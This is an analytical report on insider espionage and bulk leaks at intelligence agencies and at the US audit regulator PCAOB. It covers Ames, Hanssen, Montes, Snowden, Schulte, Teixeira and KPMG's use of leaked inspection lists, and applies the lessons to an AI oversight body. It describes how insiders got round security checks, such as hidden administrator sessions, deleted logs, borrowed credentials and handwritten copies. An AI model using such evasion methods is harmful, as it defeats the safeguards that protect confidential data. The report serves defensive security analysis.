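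In late 2000 the FBI obtained information that identified Hanssen. The public summary of the inquiry does not name the source, but by most later accounts a former Russian intelligence officer sold the bureau a KGB file on "Ramon Garcia" for about $7 million. The file included a recording of a voice that FBI staff recognised. Agents arrested him on 18 February 2001, about two months before he had to retire.

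### Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency

Ana Montes was already a Cuban agent when she joined the DIA in September 1985. She was working at the Justice Department and studying for a master's degree when a fellow student introduced her to Cuban intelligence officers in late 1984. She opposed American policy in Central America, especially its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and the Cubans encouraged her to find a job with better access. Jaros and colleagues assume that insiders rarely arrive intending harm, but Montes did.

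Montes became one of the US government's leading analysts on Cuba. She memorised documents at work instead of taking them home, so a guard who searched her bag would have found nothing. At home she typed up what she remembered, and she passed it to her handlers on encrypted disks, often over lunch. She received coded instructions by shortwave radio. She gave Cuba the identities of four American undercover officers and much other information, and accepted little money beyond her expenses.

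A colleague reported his unease about Montes in 1996. A DIA investigator interviewed her, found her answers plausible and closed the matter. She had passed a polygraph test two years earlier. The FBI then learned that Cuba had an agent somewhere in the US government, but it had only a partial description and did not know who it was. In 2000 the same DIA investigator heard the description and thought of Montes. The FBI arrested her on 21 September 2001, sooner than it had planned, because her job was about to give her access to plans for the war in Afghanistan. She pleaded guilty in 2002 and received a 25-year sentence.

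### Herman Simm, Estonian defence ministry

Herman Simm was a senior police officer in Soviet Estonia and ran the national police for a time after independence. He joined the defence ministry in 1995. While he was on holiday in Tunisia that year, a former KGB officer he knew from Soviet days approached him and recruited him for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Simm rose to head the ministry's security department, where he was responsible for protecting state secrets and dealt with security clearances. After Estonia joined NATO in 2004, his department also looked after the alliance's classified documents. He copied material for the SVR for about thirteen years, for money. His later handler posed as a Portuguese businessman.

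Estonian officers arrested Simm in September 2008, and in February 2009 a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison for treason and ordered him to pay about 20 million kroons (roughly €1.3 million) in damages. The trial was closed, and Estonia has published nothing like the American inquiries, so how he was discovered is less certain. According to press reports, his handler made the mistake of trying to recruit another official in the region and was reported. After the arrest, journalists also pointed to property that looked expensive for a civil servant. Simm's Soviet career was public knowledge, but in the 1990s Estonia had few experienced police officers without one.

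### Nathan Laatsch, Defense Intelligence Agency

Nathan Laatsch's attempt at espionage lasted less than three months, and no foreign state is known to have received anything from him. He was an IT specialist with a Top Secret clearance who joined the DIA in 2019. In March 2025 he emailed what he believed was a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information because he objected to the Trump administration. News reports have identified the country as Germany, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*.

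Someone tipped off the FBI about the email. Laatsch had attached photographs of two government identity cards to prove who he was, with his name and face blacked out. Investigators identified him from other details still legible on one card, according to court records described in ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. An undercover FBI agent then replied to him, pretending to write for the foreign government.

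Laatsch copied classified text by hand onto a notepad at his desk and carried the pages out in his socks and lunchbox. On 1 May he left a thumb drive with nine documents in a park in Virginia. When asked what he wanted in return, he requested citizenship and said he did not need money but would not refuse it. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, after he transferred a second batch.

He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 to transmitting national defence information. The plea agreement requires him to recommend a sentence of at least 11 years and prosecutors to recommend no more than 18. The judge is due to sentence him on 27 January 2027.

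### Egisto Ott, Austria

In the most recent European verdict, on 20 May 2026, a Vienna jury found Egisto Ott guilty of spying for Russia and abusing his office. Ott had been a chief inspector at the BVT, Austria's now-dissolved domestic intelligence service. The court sentenced him to 49 months in prison. According to Vindobona's *Vienna Espionage Thriller*, prosecutors had been investigating him since 2017, and the court would have added four months if the proceedings had not taken so long. His lawyer announced an appeal, so the verdict was not final.

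Ott's access was partly that of an ordinary police officer. Between 2015 and 2020 he collected personal data from police databases, according to Cumhuriyet's *Avusturya’da casusluk depremi*, and prosecutors said he passed it to Russian contacts and to Jan Marsalek. Marsalek, a fugitive executive of the collapsed payments company Wirecard, had ties to Russian intelligence. The jury also found that Ott had sold an encrypted laptop holding another EU country's intelligence for €20,000. He also passed on data from three phones that belonged to senior interior ministry staff and had fallen into the water on an outing in 2017.

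After a Russian agent shot a Chechen exile dead in Berlin in 2019, Ott wrote an analysis for Russian intelligence of what had gone wrong, Kurier's *Amtsmissbrauch* reported. He also looked up the Vienna address of the investigative journalist Christo Grozev, and burglars later entered Grozev's flat. Ott said he had only wanted to contact Grozev. The jury acquitted Ott of fraud and of one count of bribery.

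Prosecutors attributed Egisto Ott's conduct to money and disappointment with his career. Ott denies working for Moscow and says he was taking part in a secret operation with a Western service. In July 2026 Vienna prosecutors filed a further charge, for breach of official secrecy, against him and his former superior Martin Weiss, according to News.at's *Weitere Anklage gegen Egisto Ott* (2026).

| Mole | Active | Reward or motive | What led to discovery |
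|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1985–1994 | About $2.5 million | Years of work on lost agents, then bank records; a Russian source's part is disputed |
| Hanssen | 1979–81, 1985–91, 1999–2001 | At least $571,000 and three diamonds; recognition; excitement | Information from the Russian side |
| Montes | 1985–2001 | Political conviction; expenses | Intelligence about an unnamed Cuban agent, which a DIA investigator matched to her |
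| Simm | 1995–2008 | Money | Reportedly, his handler's failed approach to another official |
| Laatsch | March–May 2025 | Political anger; hope of citizenship | A tip about his emailed offer |
| Ott (appeal announced) | About 2015 onwards | Money and career disappointment, according to prosecutors | Foreign services' warnings in 2017, followed by a long investigation |

### Did their colleagues trust them too much?

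There is good evidence that the agencies struggled to suspect their own officers. In 1986 a presidential advisory board examined the case of Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA trainee who had sold secrets to the KGB. It concluded that nobody in the CIA's Soviet division could "think the unthinkable" and suspect that a fellow officer might be a spy. The CIA's director, William Casey, wrote to his head of operations, Clair George, that he was appalled by the handling of the case. Ames had handed over his list of sources a year earlier, and he went on spying for almost eight more years.

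But individual colleagues were often suspicious. Hanssen's co-workers decided that he could not keep a secret and quietly tried to limit what he saw. His brother-in-law Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor in 1990 that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer, but the supervisor dismissed it. A colleague reported Montes, and one of Ames's colleagues reported his spending in 1989. The FBI repeated the mistake after Hanssen. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that supervisors failed to act promptly when staff raised concerns about Leandro Aragoncillo, an analyst who was sending documents to opposition leaders in the Philippines, and that the bureau investigated aggressively only after another agency alerted it.

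The agencies had no way to put these suspicions together, so each office had only a fairly minor problem on file. No FBI rule required Wauck's supervisor to pass the report on, and the bureau had no central office to receive it. The CIA's security staff wrote memos about Ames's drunkenness that his managers apparently never saw. The medical office that assessed his drinking did not ask the security office what it knew.

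Spotting Ames looks easier in hindsight than it was. He said that other officers in his directorate drank far more than he did, and the files of a hundred loyal officers might also include a few lost briefcases. Missing the signs in his spending is harder to excuse, because he paid cash for a house worth nearly eight times his salary, which very few civil servants do. The CIA looked into his spending but accepted the story that his wife's family was rich. When it had investigated her before the marriage, friends had mentioned a wealthy Colombian family, but nobody had checked her finances in Colombia.

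### Did investigators pursue the wrong person?

When the FBI was hunting the mole who turned out to be Robert Hanssen, one of its own agents, it assumed from the start that the mole worked for the CIA. It investigated an innocent CIA officer for years and sent the Justice Department a report that appeared to seek his prosecution. The FBI later exonerated him. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the bureau never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee during that search, although it had information suggesting that the mole might be one.

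Moles also covered for each other without meaning to. Howard had betrayed some of the same operations as Ames, so when Howard fled in September 1985, his betrayal seemed to explain the losses. By the end of the year the CIA knew that he had never had access to several of the dead agents' cases. It then tested whether the KGB was reading its communications, and a senior official suggested that each operation had failed for a separate reason. Ames and Hanssen had both named Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, two KGB officers who were spying for the FBI, to the KGB, so finding one traitor did not prove that there wasn't another.

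The German foreign intelligence service, the BND, had a similar problem in the case of Carsten L., whom the press has named as Carsten Linke. He has been on trial since December 2023, accused of passing secrets to Russia. Der Spiegel reported in *Weiterer Verdächtiger in BND-Spionageaffäre festgenommen* that investigators at first also suspected a female colleague, then largely cleared her.

Still, a wrong suspect explains only the delay after an investigation starts. Hanssen had first spied about fifteen years before the FBI focused on the CIA officer, and for most of that time nobody was investigating any FBI employee. Montes had worked for Cuba for over a decade before the search that caught her began. Hanssen was also inactive for about twelve of his twenty-one years as a spy, apart from one failed approach in 1993. He knew about the new mole hunt when it began in 1991, and he stopped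 spying.

### Did they escape the checks?

In his 25 years at the FBI, Hanssen never took a polygraph test or completed a financial disclosure form, and the bureau reinvestigated his background only once. The bureau's checks were weak in general, so this was not a privilege of his rank. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found "essentially no deterrence to espionage at the FBI" between 1979 and 2001.

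Ames and Montes both passed their checks. A routine background investigation in early 1983 described Ames as a social drinker who could become "a bit enthusiastic". He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991, while working for Moscow. A lack of checks therefore explains the FBI's failure much better than the CIA's or the DIA's.

Ott's employer, the BVT, mishandled a warning about him. In 2017, foreign intelligence services, reportedly including the CIA and MI6, raised concerns because he had been forwarding data from his official email to a private account. *Jury finds former Austrian intelligence officer Egisto Ott guilty of espionage*, an article in The Insider, reports that Ott's direct superior at the time was Weiss, himself an associate of Marsalek. The Insider is not a neutral party, because Ott helped to watch its editor and its lead investigator, Grozev. The BVT suspended Ott, but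 his network kept operating, and police did not arrest him until March 2024.

### Where did the break come from?

No routine internal control, such as a bag search, periodic reinvestigation, polygraph test or review of computer logs, started the successful investigation in any of the six cases. A source on the other side was clearly decisive in catching Hanssen and may have helped catch Ames. Other outside information, such as intelligence about an unnamed agent or a warning from an allied service, exposed Montes, Simm, Laatsch and Ott.

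A clue from Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB defector, likewise led the CIA to Howard. Linke's employer, the BND, reportedly learned of him from a foreign service. VOL.AT's *BND-Mitarbeiter wegen Spionage für Russland festgenommen* reported that the BND's president at the time said only that the agency had found out in the course of its intelligence work.

Suspicions can also arise by chance. In October 2026 German police arrested August Hanning, who led the BND from 1998 to 2005, on suspicion of spying. Detectives investigating an unrelated child abduction had seized a storage device from him and found secret BND documents on it, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Ex-BND-Chef Hanning wegen Spionageverdachts festgenommen*. So far these are only allegations.

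These famous cases are a bad sample, though, because a would-be mole who is put off by an interview or loses a job over a check never goes on trial. Even among spies who are caught, Jaros and colleagues found that a twenty-year career is unusual. The CIA's controls did stop Howard before his posting to Moscow. He made damaging admissions during a polygraph test in 1983, and the agency dismissed him. But it had already told him about its Moscow operations, and he sold that information because he resented the dismissal.

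Internal records were also essential for finding a spy once somebody knew there was one. Bank deposits tied Ames to his meetings. But when the FBI learned in 1986 that the Soviets had arrested Motorin and Martynov, it could not work out which of its employees had known about them, because it had kept poor track of its documents. A task force investigated and reported a year later that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI, although Hanssen was working there at the time.

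An AI regulator would find it harder than the CIA did to notice a mole. The CIA knew something was wrong because its agents were disappearing, but a regulator would see no such loss if an official copied a developer's security plan. It also has no sources inside foreign intelligence services, so it would depend on its country's intelligence agencies to learn that someone was selling its files, and on its own access records to work out who.

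### The people who run security are insiders too

Other Estonian officials had to satisfy Simm that they were handling secrets properly. A mole in that position learns which documents are worth stealing and how the ministry protects them. He also sees some of what vetting finds out about his colleagues, such as debts and affairs, which a foreign intelligence service wants to know before it approaches someone.

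German prosecutors' case against Linke raises the same worry. He had been a unit head in the BND's technical intelligence department, which intercepts communications, and prosecutors say he was offered a stake in an African mining project, according to Der Tagesspiegel's *Prozess gegen BND-Mann wegen Landesverrats*. Shortly before his arrest in December 2022, the BND moved him to its security department, where he would have handled vetting of staff and applicants. He is accused of passing only nine documents, but Der Spiegel pointed out that in the new job he could have given Moscow intimate details about hundreds of BND employees. His trial was still running in October 2026. Decades earlier, Heinz Felfe led the BND's work against Soviet espionage while working for the KGB, until his arrest in 1961, according to Antenne Bayern's *BND-Affären*.

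Laatsch appears to have been a technician who served the people looking for insiders, a more modest role than some headlines imply. *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*, the announcement of his arrest by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia, describes him as an IT specialist who "works with the Insider Threat Division". ALXnow and JNS place him inside the division, which is compatible with his own email, where he claimed "a technical role in support of our internal Office of Security". Neither the announcement nor the reports of his plea show that he investigated anyone himself.

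A technician may know what the monitoring software records. Laatsch wrote his notes by hand, which leaves no record of a file being printed or copied, although nobody has shown that he chose the method for that reason. Office cameras filmed him tearing pages from a notepad and folding them into his socks, but the footage dates from 15 April onwards, after the FBI had begun its operation. It therefore confirmed a suspicion that had come from outside the agency.

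A mole who can see a mole hunt can pass its findings to his handlers, as Hanssen did when he gave the KGB an FBI report on possible Soviet penetrations. In the spring of 1999 he found the files on the bureau's most important Russian espionage case, which staff had put in the computer system by mistake. The case was the hunt for Hanssen himself, but the FBI still believed the mole was a CIA officer. Within a day Hanssen had the officer's name, and he decided to warn the KGB to save the man.

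## Why do cleared staff leak in bulk without working for a foreign state?

Ames and Hanssen were useful to Moscow for as long as they kept their jobs. Someone who wants to make secrets public needs only to copy the files and publish them, and can resign the next day. Four Americans with security clearances have leaked this way since 2010: Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte and Jack Teixeira. A fifth, the CIA analyst Asif Rahman, leaked far less, and investigators identified him within weeks. No public evidence shows that any of the five was working for a foreign state at the time.

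| Leaker | Job | Taken | Published | First removal to discovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manning | Army intelligence analyst | More than 700,000 documents | Most of them | About five months | 35 years; freed in 2017 after seven |
| Snowden | NSA contractor, mainly a systems administrator | Nearly 1.5 million documents (official estimate) | Fewer than 1,500 by August 2016 | Almost 11 months | Charged but never tried; Russian citizen since 2022 |
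| Schulte | CIA software developer | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes (official estimate) | Nearly 9,000 documents and files | Ten and a half months | 40 years, partly for child abuse images |
| Teixeira | Air National Guard IT technician | Hundreds of documents | At least dozens; no official total | More than a year | 15 years |
| Rahman | CIA analyst | At least 12 top secret documents | Two | About six months | 37 months |

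### Access wider than the job

Manning was 22 and worked at a base near Baghdad, where she studied Shia militias. She didn't need cables from the American embassy in Iceland for her work, but the first cable she leaked came from there. After the attacks of September 2001, critics blamed agencies for hoarding information, and the State Department later put many of its cables on a network open to hundreds of thousands of government staff. In early 2010 Manning copied about 250,000 cables and even more battlefield reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. She carried files out of the secure room on discs that looked like the music CDs soldiers often brought in, and sent the files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents.

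Snowden was a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii, employed by the contractor Dell. Administrators maintain the machines that hold other people's files, so they can often open files they have no reason to read. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016), he took an estimated 1.5 million classified documents. The committee's heavily redacted review describes fairly simple methods. He began with bulk web-downloading programs that the NSA kept on its networks for legitimate maintenance. He then used his privileges to search colleagues' personal drives, and got several co-workers to give him their credentials. One of them later lost his clearance and resigned.

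A fellow administrator saw that Snowden's network drive was unusually full and asked him why. He replied that he was downloading software patches, which was part of his job. The NSA's alerts for abnormal traffic did not go off, because he legitimately moved large amounts of data between servers. He took the files out on removable media, using a type of workstation that the NSA's auditing did not fully cover. In March 2013 he moved to an analyst's job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which gave him access to more documents. His new desk had no such workstation, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old office after hours to take the files out.

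Schulte wrote software for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which builds hacking tools, and for a time he also administered one of its servers. The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes the trial evidence. In March 2016, after he fell out with another developer, managers moved him to a different branch. In April he restored his own administrator rights to a project he had left. The managers noticed, warned him and ordered that all developers' administrator rights be transferred to another division. But he had secretly left an administrator session open on a server. On 20 April, after his colleagues went home, he used it to break into the backups, copied the entire archive of tools and deleted hundreds of log files. He sent the archive to WikiLeaks from his home computer.

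Teixeira maintained computer networks for the 102nd Intelligence Wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He needed a Top Secret clearance because the networks carried intelligence, but his job did not require him to read it. From 2022 he searched for reports on the war in Ukraine and other subjects and shared them with friends on Discord, a chat service. At first he typed out what he had read, but later he printed documents, took them home and posted photographs of them.

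Clearance alone could not have stopped any of these leaks, since all four leakers had it. The need-to-know rule failed because the computer systems did little to enforce it.

### How much did they really take?

Manning's total is the most reliable because WikiLeaks published most of what she sent. Agencies reconstructed the totals for Snowden and Schulte afterwards, and they had not been watching closely at the time.

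According to the House Intelligence Committee, the press had published or cited less than 0.1% of Snowden's 1.5 million documents by August 2016, or fewer than 1,500. The number he gave to reporters lies somewhere between those two figures. Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, guessed in 2013 that it was between 50,000 and 200,000. Nobody outside a few governments and newsrooms can check these numbers. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, and relied on officials who had read reports of other people's interviews. Snowden and his supporters dispute much of the committee's review, as the title of The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) suggests.

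The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) is more open about its uncertainty, estimating that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The network he stole from had no effective monitoring, and the task force called its conclusions educated assumptions. WikiLeaks published nearly 9,000 documents and files, according to TechTarget, and claimed to hold far more. The task force believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which contained the finished versions of the tools. The CIA had protected that folder better, and at several terabytes it was harder to copy.

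After a bulk leak, an agency has to plan for all the documents that may have been taken, not just the smaller number published. The Pentagon assumed an adversary might have all 1.5 million documents attributed to Snowden, so it reviewed every one, and by June 2016 it had identified 13 high-risk problems. Much of the burden of a bulk leak comes from documents that may never have reached anyone.

### What went wrong in the organisations?

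Senator Ron Wyden made public a redacted excerpt of the CIA task force's report. The task force found that the agency's developers shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive tools were not in separate compartments, old data stayed available to users indefinitely, and the controls on removable media did not work. Shared passwords are especially damaging because logs of an administrator account's use then cannot show which person used it.

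The network nevertheless met every CIA requirement at the time. The agency had certified it but largely let the units that ran such "mission systems" police themselves. The CIA monitored user activity on its main office network but not on the network that held the hacking tools. It also gave extra security reviews to people with powerful accounts on the main network, but not to people, such as Schulte, with equivalent accounts on mission systems.

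The task force also found that the CIA's medical, personnel, security and counterintelligence offices did not always combine what they knew with what line managers knew, so the agency missed signs that someone with access had become an unacceptable risk. The Senate committee had described much the same gap in the Ames case more than twenty years earlier.

The Air Force Inspector General found that a few members of Teixeira's unit knew enough to see a pattern in his behavior and deliberately did not report it in full, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. In September 2022 a colleague saw him take notes on classified intelligence and put the paper in his pocket. Supervisors told him to stop taking notes and, the next month, to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence. In January 2023 another colleague caught him reading material unrelated to his job. If any of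 those members had reported everything they knew, the leak might have ended months earlier.

The inspector general also criticised how the unit worked. On night shifts, technicians could be alone for hours, and nobody monitored what they printed. The unit had encouraged them to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. That was a reasonable way to motivate people who repair cables, but it made the need-to-know rule less clear and Teixeira's curiosity look more normal than it was.

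The Air Force found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported. They had seen him reading too much, which is a much weaker warning sign than posting secrets online. The Air National Guard still disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. It relieved the wing's commander, Colonel Sean Riley, and took the intelligence group off its mission, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023).

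Agencies were slow to learn from each other's losses. The CIA's task force admitted that the agency had known from earlier breaches elsewhere which safeguards it needed but had been too slow to introduce them. After Snowden, the NSA drew up a list of improvements, including a rule requiring two people for any transfer to removable media. The House Intelligence Committee believed that such measures would have stopped him or greatly reduced what he took. More than a year after his first disclosures, the NSA had still not finished introducing two-stage authentication (a second proof of identity at login) for its administrators, a fairly simple item on the list. Four items were still outstanding in August 2016, and six years later Teixeira was printing secrets unobserved.

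### Did they act from conviction or resentment?

Manning told her court-martial that she wanted to start a public debate about American foreign policy and the conduct of its wars. The judge acquitted her of aiding the enemy but convicted her of most other charges, and President Obama commuted her 35-year sentence. Snowden says that he acted to expose mass surveillance. (Whether either leak was justified is a separate question from how it happened.)

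Snowden has named a "breaking point" in March 2013, when the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, misled Congress about NSA surveillance. The House Intelligence Committee replied that he began mass downloads on 12 July 2012, eight months earlier. About three weeks before those downloads, a manager had rebuked him for copying a senior executive into an email quarrel. The committee is right that Clapper's testimony can't have prompted Snowden to start, since he had already written to the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012. But the timing does not prove that he acted out of resentment. He could have been both angry with his manager and sincerely opposed to surveillance, and the quarrel may only have removed a reason to hold back.

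Resentment is much clearer in Schulte's case. Prosecutors said he wanted revenge on the CIA for how it had responded to his security breaches. He denied the theft throughout, so he has offered no motive. Wilder's prediction that leakers escalate fits him well. While jailed awaiting trial, he used smuggled phones to email classified information to a reporter and planned what he called an "information war" against the government.

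Teixeira had no apparent political aim. He wanted to impress and inform a small group of online friends, and seems not to have expected the documents to spread beyond them. In Herbig's terms, his motives were recognition and ingratiation, both of which had become more common among offenders who began after 1990.

Prosecutors have not accused any of the five of selling secrets. A check on bank accounts, which helped to expose Ames, would have found nothing. A dispute at work would have been a better clue in at least two of the cases, although disputes are so common that most people involved in them are surely harmless. Schulte stole the archive within weeks of his transfer, after his managers thought they had removed his access. An organisation that disciplines an administrator has to withdraw all of that person's access at once, including sessions already open, because a partial withdrawal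 leaves an angry employee a short time to act.

### Why did investigators find Rahman so quickly?

Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016 and was posted to the American embassy in Phnom Penh. On 17 October 2024 he printed two top secret documents about Israel's preparations for a strike on Iran, took them out, photographed them and sent the images to people who had no right to see them. By the next day the images were on social media with their classification markings visible, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information*. A grand jury indicted him on 7 November, and the FBI arrested him five days later as he arrived at work.

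Rizzo reported in *Former CIA analyst pleads guilty in leak of secret files on Israel* that investigators had traced the download of both documents to Rahman's embassy workstation. The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst's Plea Deal Adds Further Intrigue To Espionage Act Prosecution* noted from his statement of facts that he removed them less than a day after their creation. This made the tracing easier, because investigators knew exactly which two documents had leaked and had less than two days of records to examine. Relatively few people can have opened both documents in that time. Rahman destroyed a phone and an internet router and deleted work from his computer, but the agencies' records survived.

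Rahman had been printing classified documents and taking them home since the spring of 2024. Once, he carried out ten top secret documents in his backpack, then brought the printouts back and shredded them. Nobody is reported to have noticed. He was identified from the logs within weeks once somebody knew what had leaked, but in the preceding six months the logs had triggered no alarm that stopped him.

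Rahman's motive remains unclear. The Intercept (2024) reported that prosecutors did not claim he was working with a foreign government. He had edited his journals to conceal his opinions on American policy, which suggests a political motive without establishing one. A judge sentenced him to 37 months in June 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison*. Seven months earlier, Teixeira, who leaked far more, had received 15 years, a sentence reported in ClearanceJobs' *DOJ Indicts CIA Officer for Leaking Classified U.S. and Israeli Intelligence* (2024).

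### How do bulk leaks differ from long-term spying?

A leaker may need access for only one evening, as Schulte did, whereas a mole needs it for years. Schulte's case is extreme. Snowden removed documents for most of a year and Teixeira for longer, so their employers had many chances to stop them. But neither had to stay in his job once he had the files. A mole keeps creating evidence for as long as the spying lasts, because he has to keep meeting a handler and explaining away money.

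Leaks are usually discovered when the material is published. The CIA learned of Schulte's theft when WikiLeaks announced it, and the American government learned of Teixeira's leak when his photographs spread beyond his group of friends. Manning is a partial exception, because WikiLeaks had published little of her material when she confided in Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had met online, who reported her to the authorities.

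Finding the leaker rarely takes long once a leak is discovered, because the published documents provide clues. The FBI arrested Teixeira a week after the first major press reports. Snowden named himself within four days of the first article. Even in Schulte's case, where the logs were poor, the FBI interviewed him and searched his apartment in the month that WikiLeaks began publishing. Prosecutors did not convict him of the theft until July 2022. By contrast, the search for Ames took about eight years, because the CIA's only evidence was the loss of its agents.

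Public leaks make bulk theft look easier to detect than it is, because publication itself reveals the theft. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took classified material home for about twenty years before the FBI searched his house in 2016. Prosecutors charged him with keeping the material, not with passing it on, and nothing he did with it had alerted his employers. According to the CIA's task force, the agency might still not have known about its own loss if Schulte had given the archive to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks.

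The leakers were also mostly junior or technical. Manning and Teixeira held low military ranks, and Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira all helped to run computer systems. This is to be expected, because compartmentation divides documents among analysts, but somebody has to maintain the servers that hold all of them. That person is often young, may work for a contractor and seldom takes part in decisions about the contents. Still, five famous cases cannot show that technical staff are more likely to leak than other employees. They may only leak more documents each time. Senior officials disclose secrets too, but usually by talking to a reporter about one subject, so no archive goes missing and the leak seldom leads to a trial.

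A file server administrator at an AI oversight body could take more than any model tester could, perhaps including security plans from every developer. The body will probably also attract people with strong convictions about the dangers of AI, and some may come to think the public should see a hidden test result. If one of them published it, the body would know the same day and could warn the developer.

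## What insider cases have regulators had?

Most of the secrets that Ames, Snowden and the others betrayed belonged to the state, whereas a regulator mainly holds secrets that companies and citizens hand over because the law requires it or because they want something approved. An AI oversight body is in the same position, so a drug regulator or a bank supervisor is probably a closer precedent for it than the CIA. Insiders at regulators have taken secrets to a company that hired them, traded on them and given them to journalists. In one contested case, prosecutors say an insider passed secrets to Chinese intelligence.

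### How KPMG got the inspectors' lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Each year its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and look for mistakes. The PCAOB keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm, because a firm that knew them early could tidy up those files and neglect the rest. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, got hold of the choices early three years running. It later admitted the facts in the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), the order that settled the case. (The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates American share markets and oversees the PCAOB.)

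KPMG needed better inspection results after the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB associate director who had worked on the team that inspected KPMG. In April 2015, shortly before he left the regulator, Sweet copied inspection files from its database to his office computer. On his last day he moved them to a personal hard drive. The files included the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB would inspect that year and its criteria for choosing them.

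Sweet started at KPMG on 4 May. He later testified that David Middendorf, the partner in charge of audit quality nationwide, asked him over lunch that day whether the PCAOB planned to inspect a particular bank's audit. Sweet indicated that it did. By his account, Middendorf told him the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Several days later, Sweet's direct superior, Thomas Whittle, asked for the list and forwarded it to Middendorf with the comment "Obviously, very sensitive." The PCAOB had officially told KPMG about fewer than half of the audits on the list.

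The 2015 list was of limited use to KPMG, which had already locked the files of all but two of the listed audits against editing. But partners who knew why the PCAOB had picked their audits could prepare better answers for the inspectors. Sweet also gave the selection criteria to a consultant KPMG was paying to predict the next year's choices.

After Sweet left the PCAOB, he needed a source inside it. His friend Cynthia Holder still led inspections there and wanted a job at KPMG. On 11 May he told her he would hand her résumé to Whittle in person. The next day he asked her for a confidential document, and she sent it within hours. In June she told him the PCAOB had cancelled a planned inspection. KPMG offered her a job in July, and she joined in August.

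The third source was Jeffrey Wada, another inspections leader and a friend of Holder's. In March 2016 he learned that the PCAOB had passed him over for promotion, and he told a colleague that it had "screwed" him. On 28 March he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients that the board planned to inspect. Software that monitors large file transfers would not have detected the call. Wada was inspecting a different audit firm at the time, so he had no obvious need to know which KPMG audits his colleagues had chosen.

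Wada's list was much more useful to KPMG than Sweet's because the audit files for the clients on it could still be changed. Auditors then had 45 days after issuing a report to finish assembling their files, and that period had not yet ended. Sweet, Holder and others reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes to the teams responsible. Another partner, David Britt, hid the purpose of the reviews by telling the teams that the work was part of a routine programme covering 35 banks.

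KPMG's inspection results improved so much that they misled the regulator. In 2016, inspectors did not criticise how KPMG had checked banks' general provisions for bad loans, a long-standing weakness. The PCAOB labelled two of the audits that Sweet had reviewed "positive quality events", meaning it wanted to find out why they had gone so well. After it learned of the leak, it inspected ten other banks' audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the same area in six. Ten audits are a small sample and the banks were different, but the contrast suggests that KPMG had mostly improved the files it expected inspectors to open.

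In February 2017 Wada gave Holder 47 stock ticker symbols, which she took to be the final list for that year. Middendorf called it "information that's too good not to use". This time the audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed far more. But Sweet warned one of the partners that inspectors were coming, and the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB. Until then the regulator had not known about the leak, which had lasted almost two years.

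In April 2016, when a KPMG partner was trying to win a Spanish bank's audit, Sweet also sent him the PCAOB's confidential comments on a competitor's audit of a different Spanish bank.

### What happened to the people involved?

KPMG agreed in June 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty for both the leak and cheating on internal training exams, though the amount is often attributed to the leak alone. Many KPMG auditors had shared exam answers or tampered with the scoring, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). In April 2022 the PCAOB (2022) fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved, the board's largest penalty against an individual in a settled case.

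The criminal cases eventually collapsed, although a New York jury convicted Middendorf and Wada in March 2019 of wire fraud, the use of electronic communications in a scheme to cheat someone of money or property. The jury acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. Judge J. Paul Oetken sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free on bail while they appealed, arguing that the inspection lists were not property.

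Prosecutors conceded the point in July 2023, in a filing under the *Motion Information Statement* of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. On 5 December the court sent the case back so that prosecutors could dismiss the charges, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023).

Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reported that Oetken also vacated the convictions of Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt, who had pleaded guilty. Holder's included one for conspiracy to defraud the SEC, a charge the change in the law had not affected. None of the six people charged still has a criminal conviction from the scheme.

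KPMG's penalty survived because it rested on the SEC's finding that the firm had broken a professional rule requiring auditors to act with integrity, and did not depend on the fraud laws. The SEC can also stop an auditor from practising before it. American AI agencies that test models by agreement have no comparable power over a developer that accepts leaked information.

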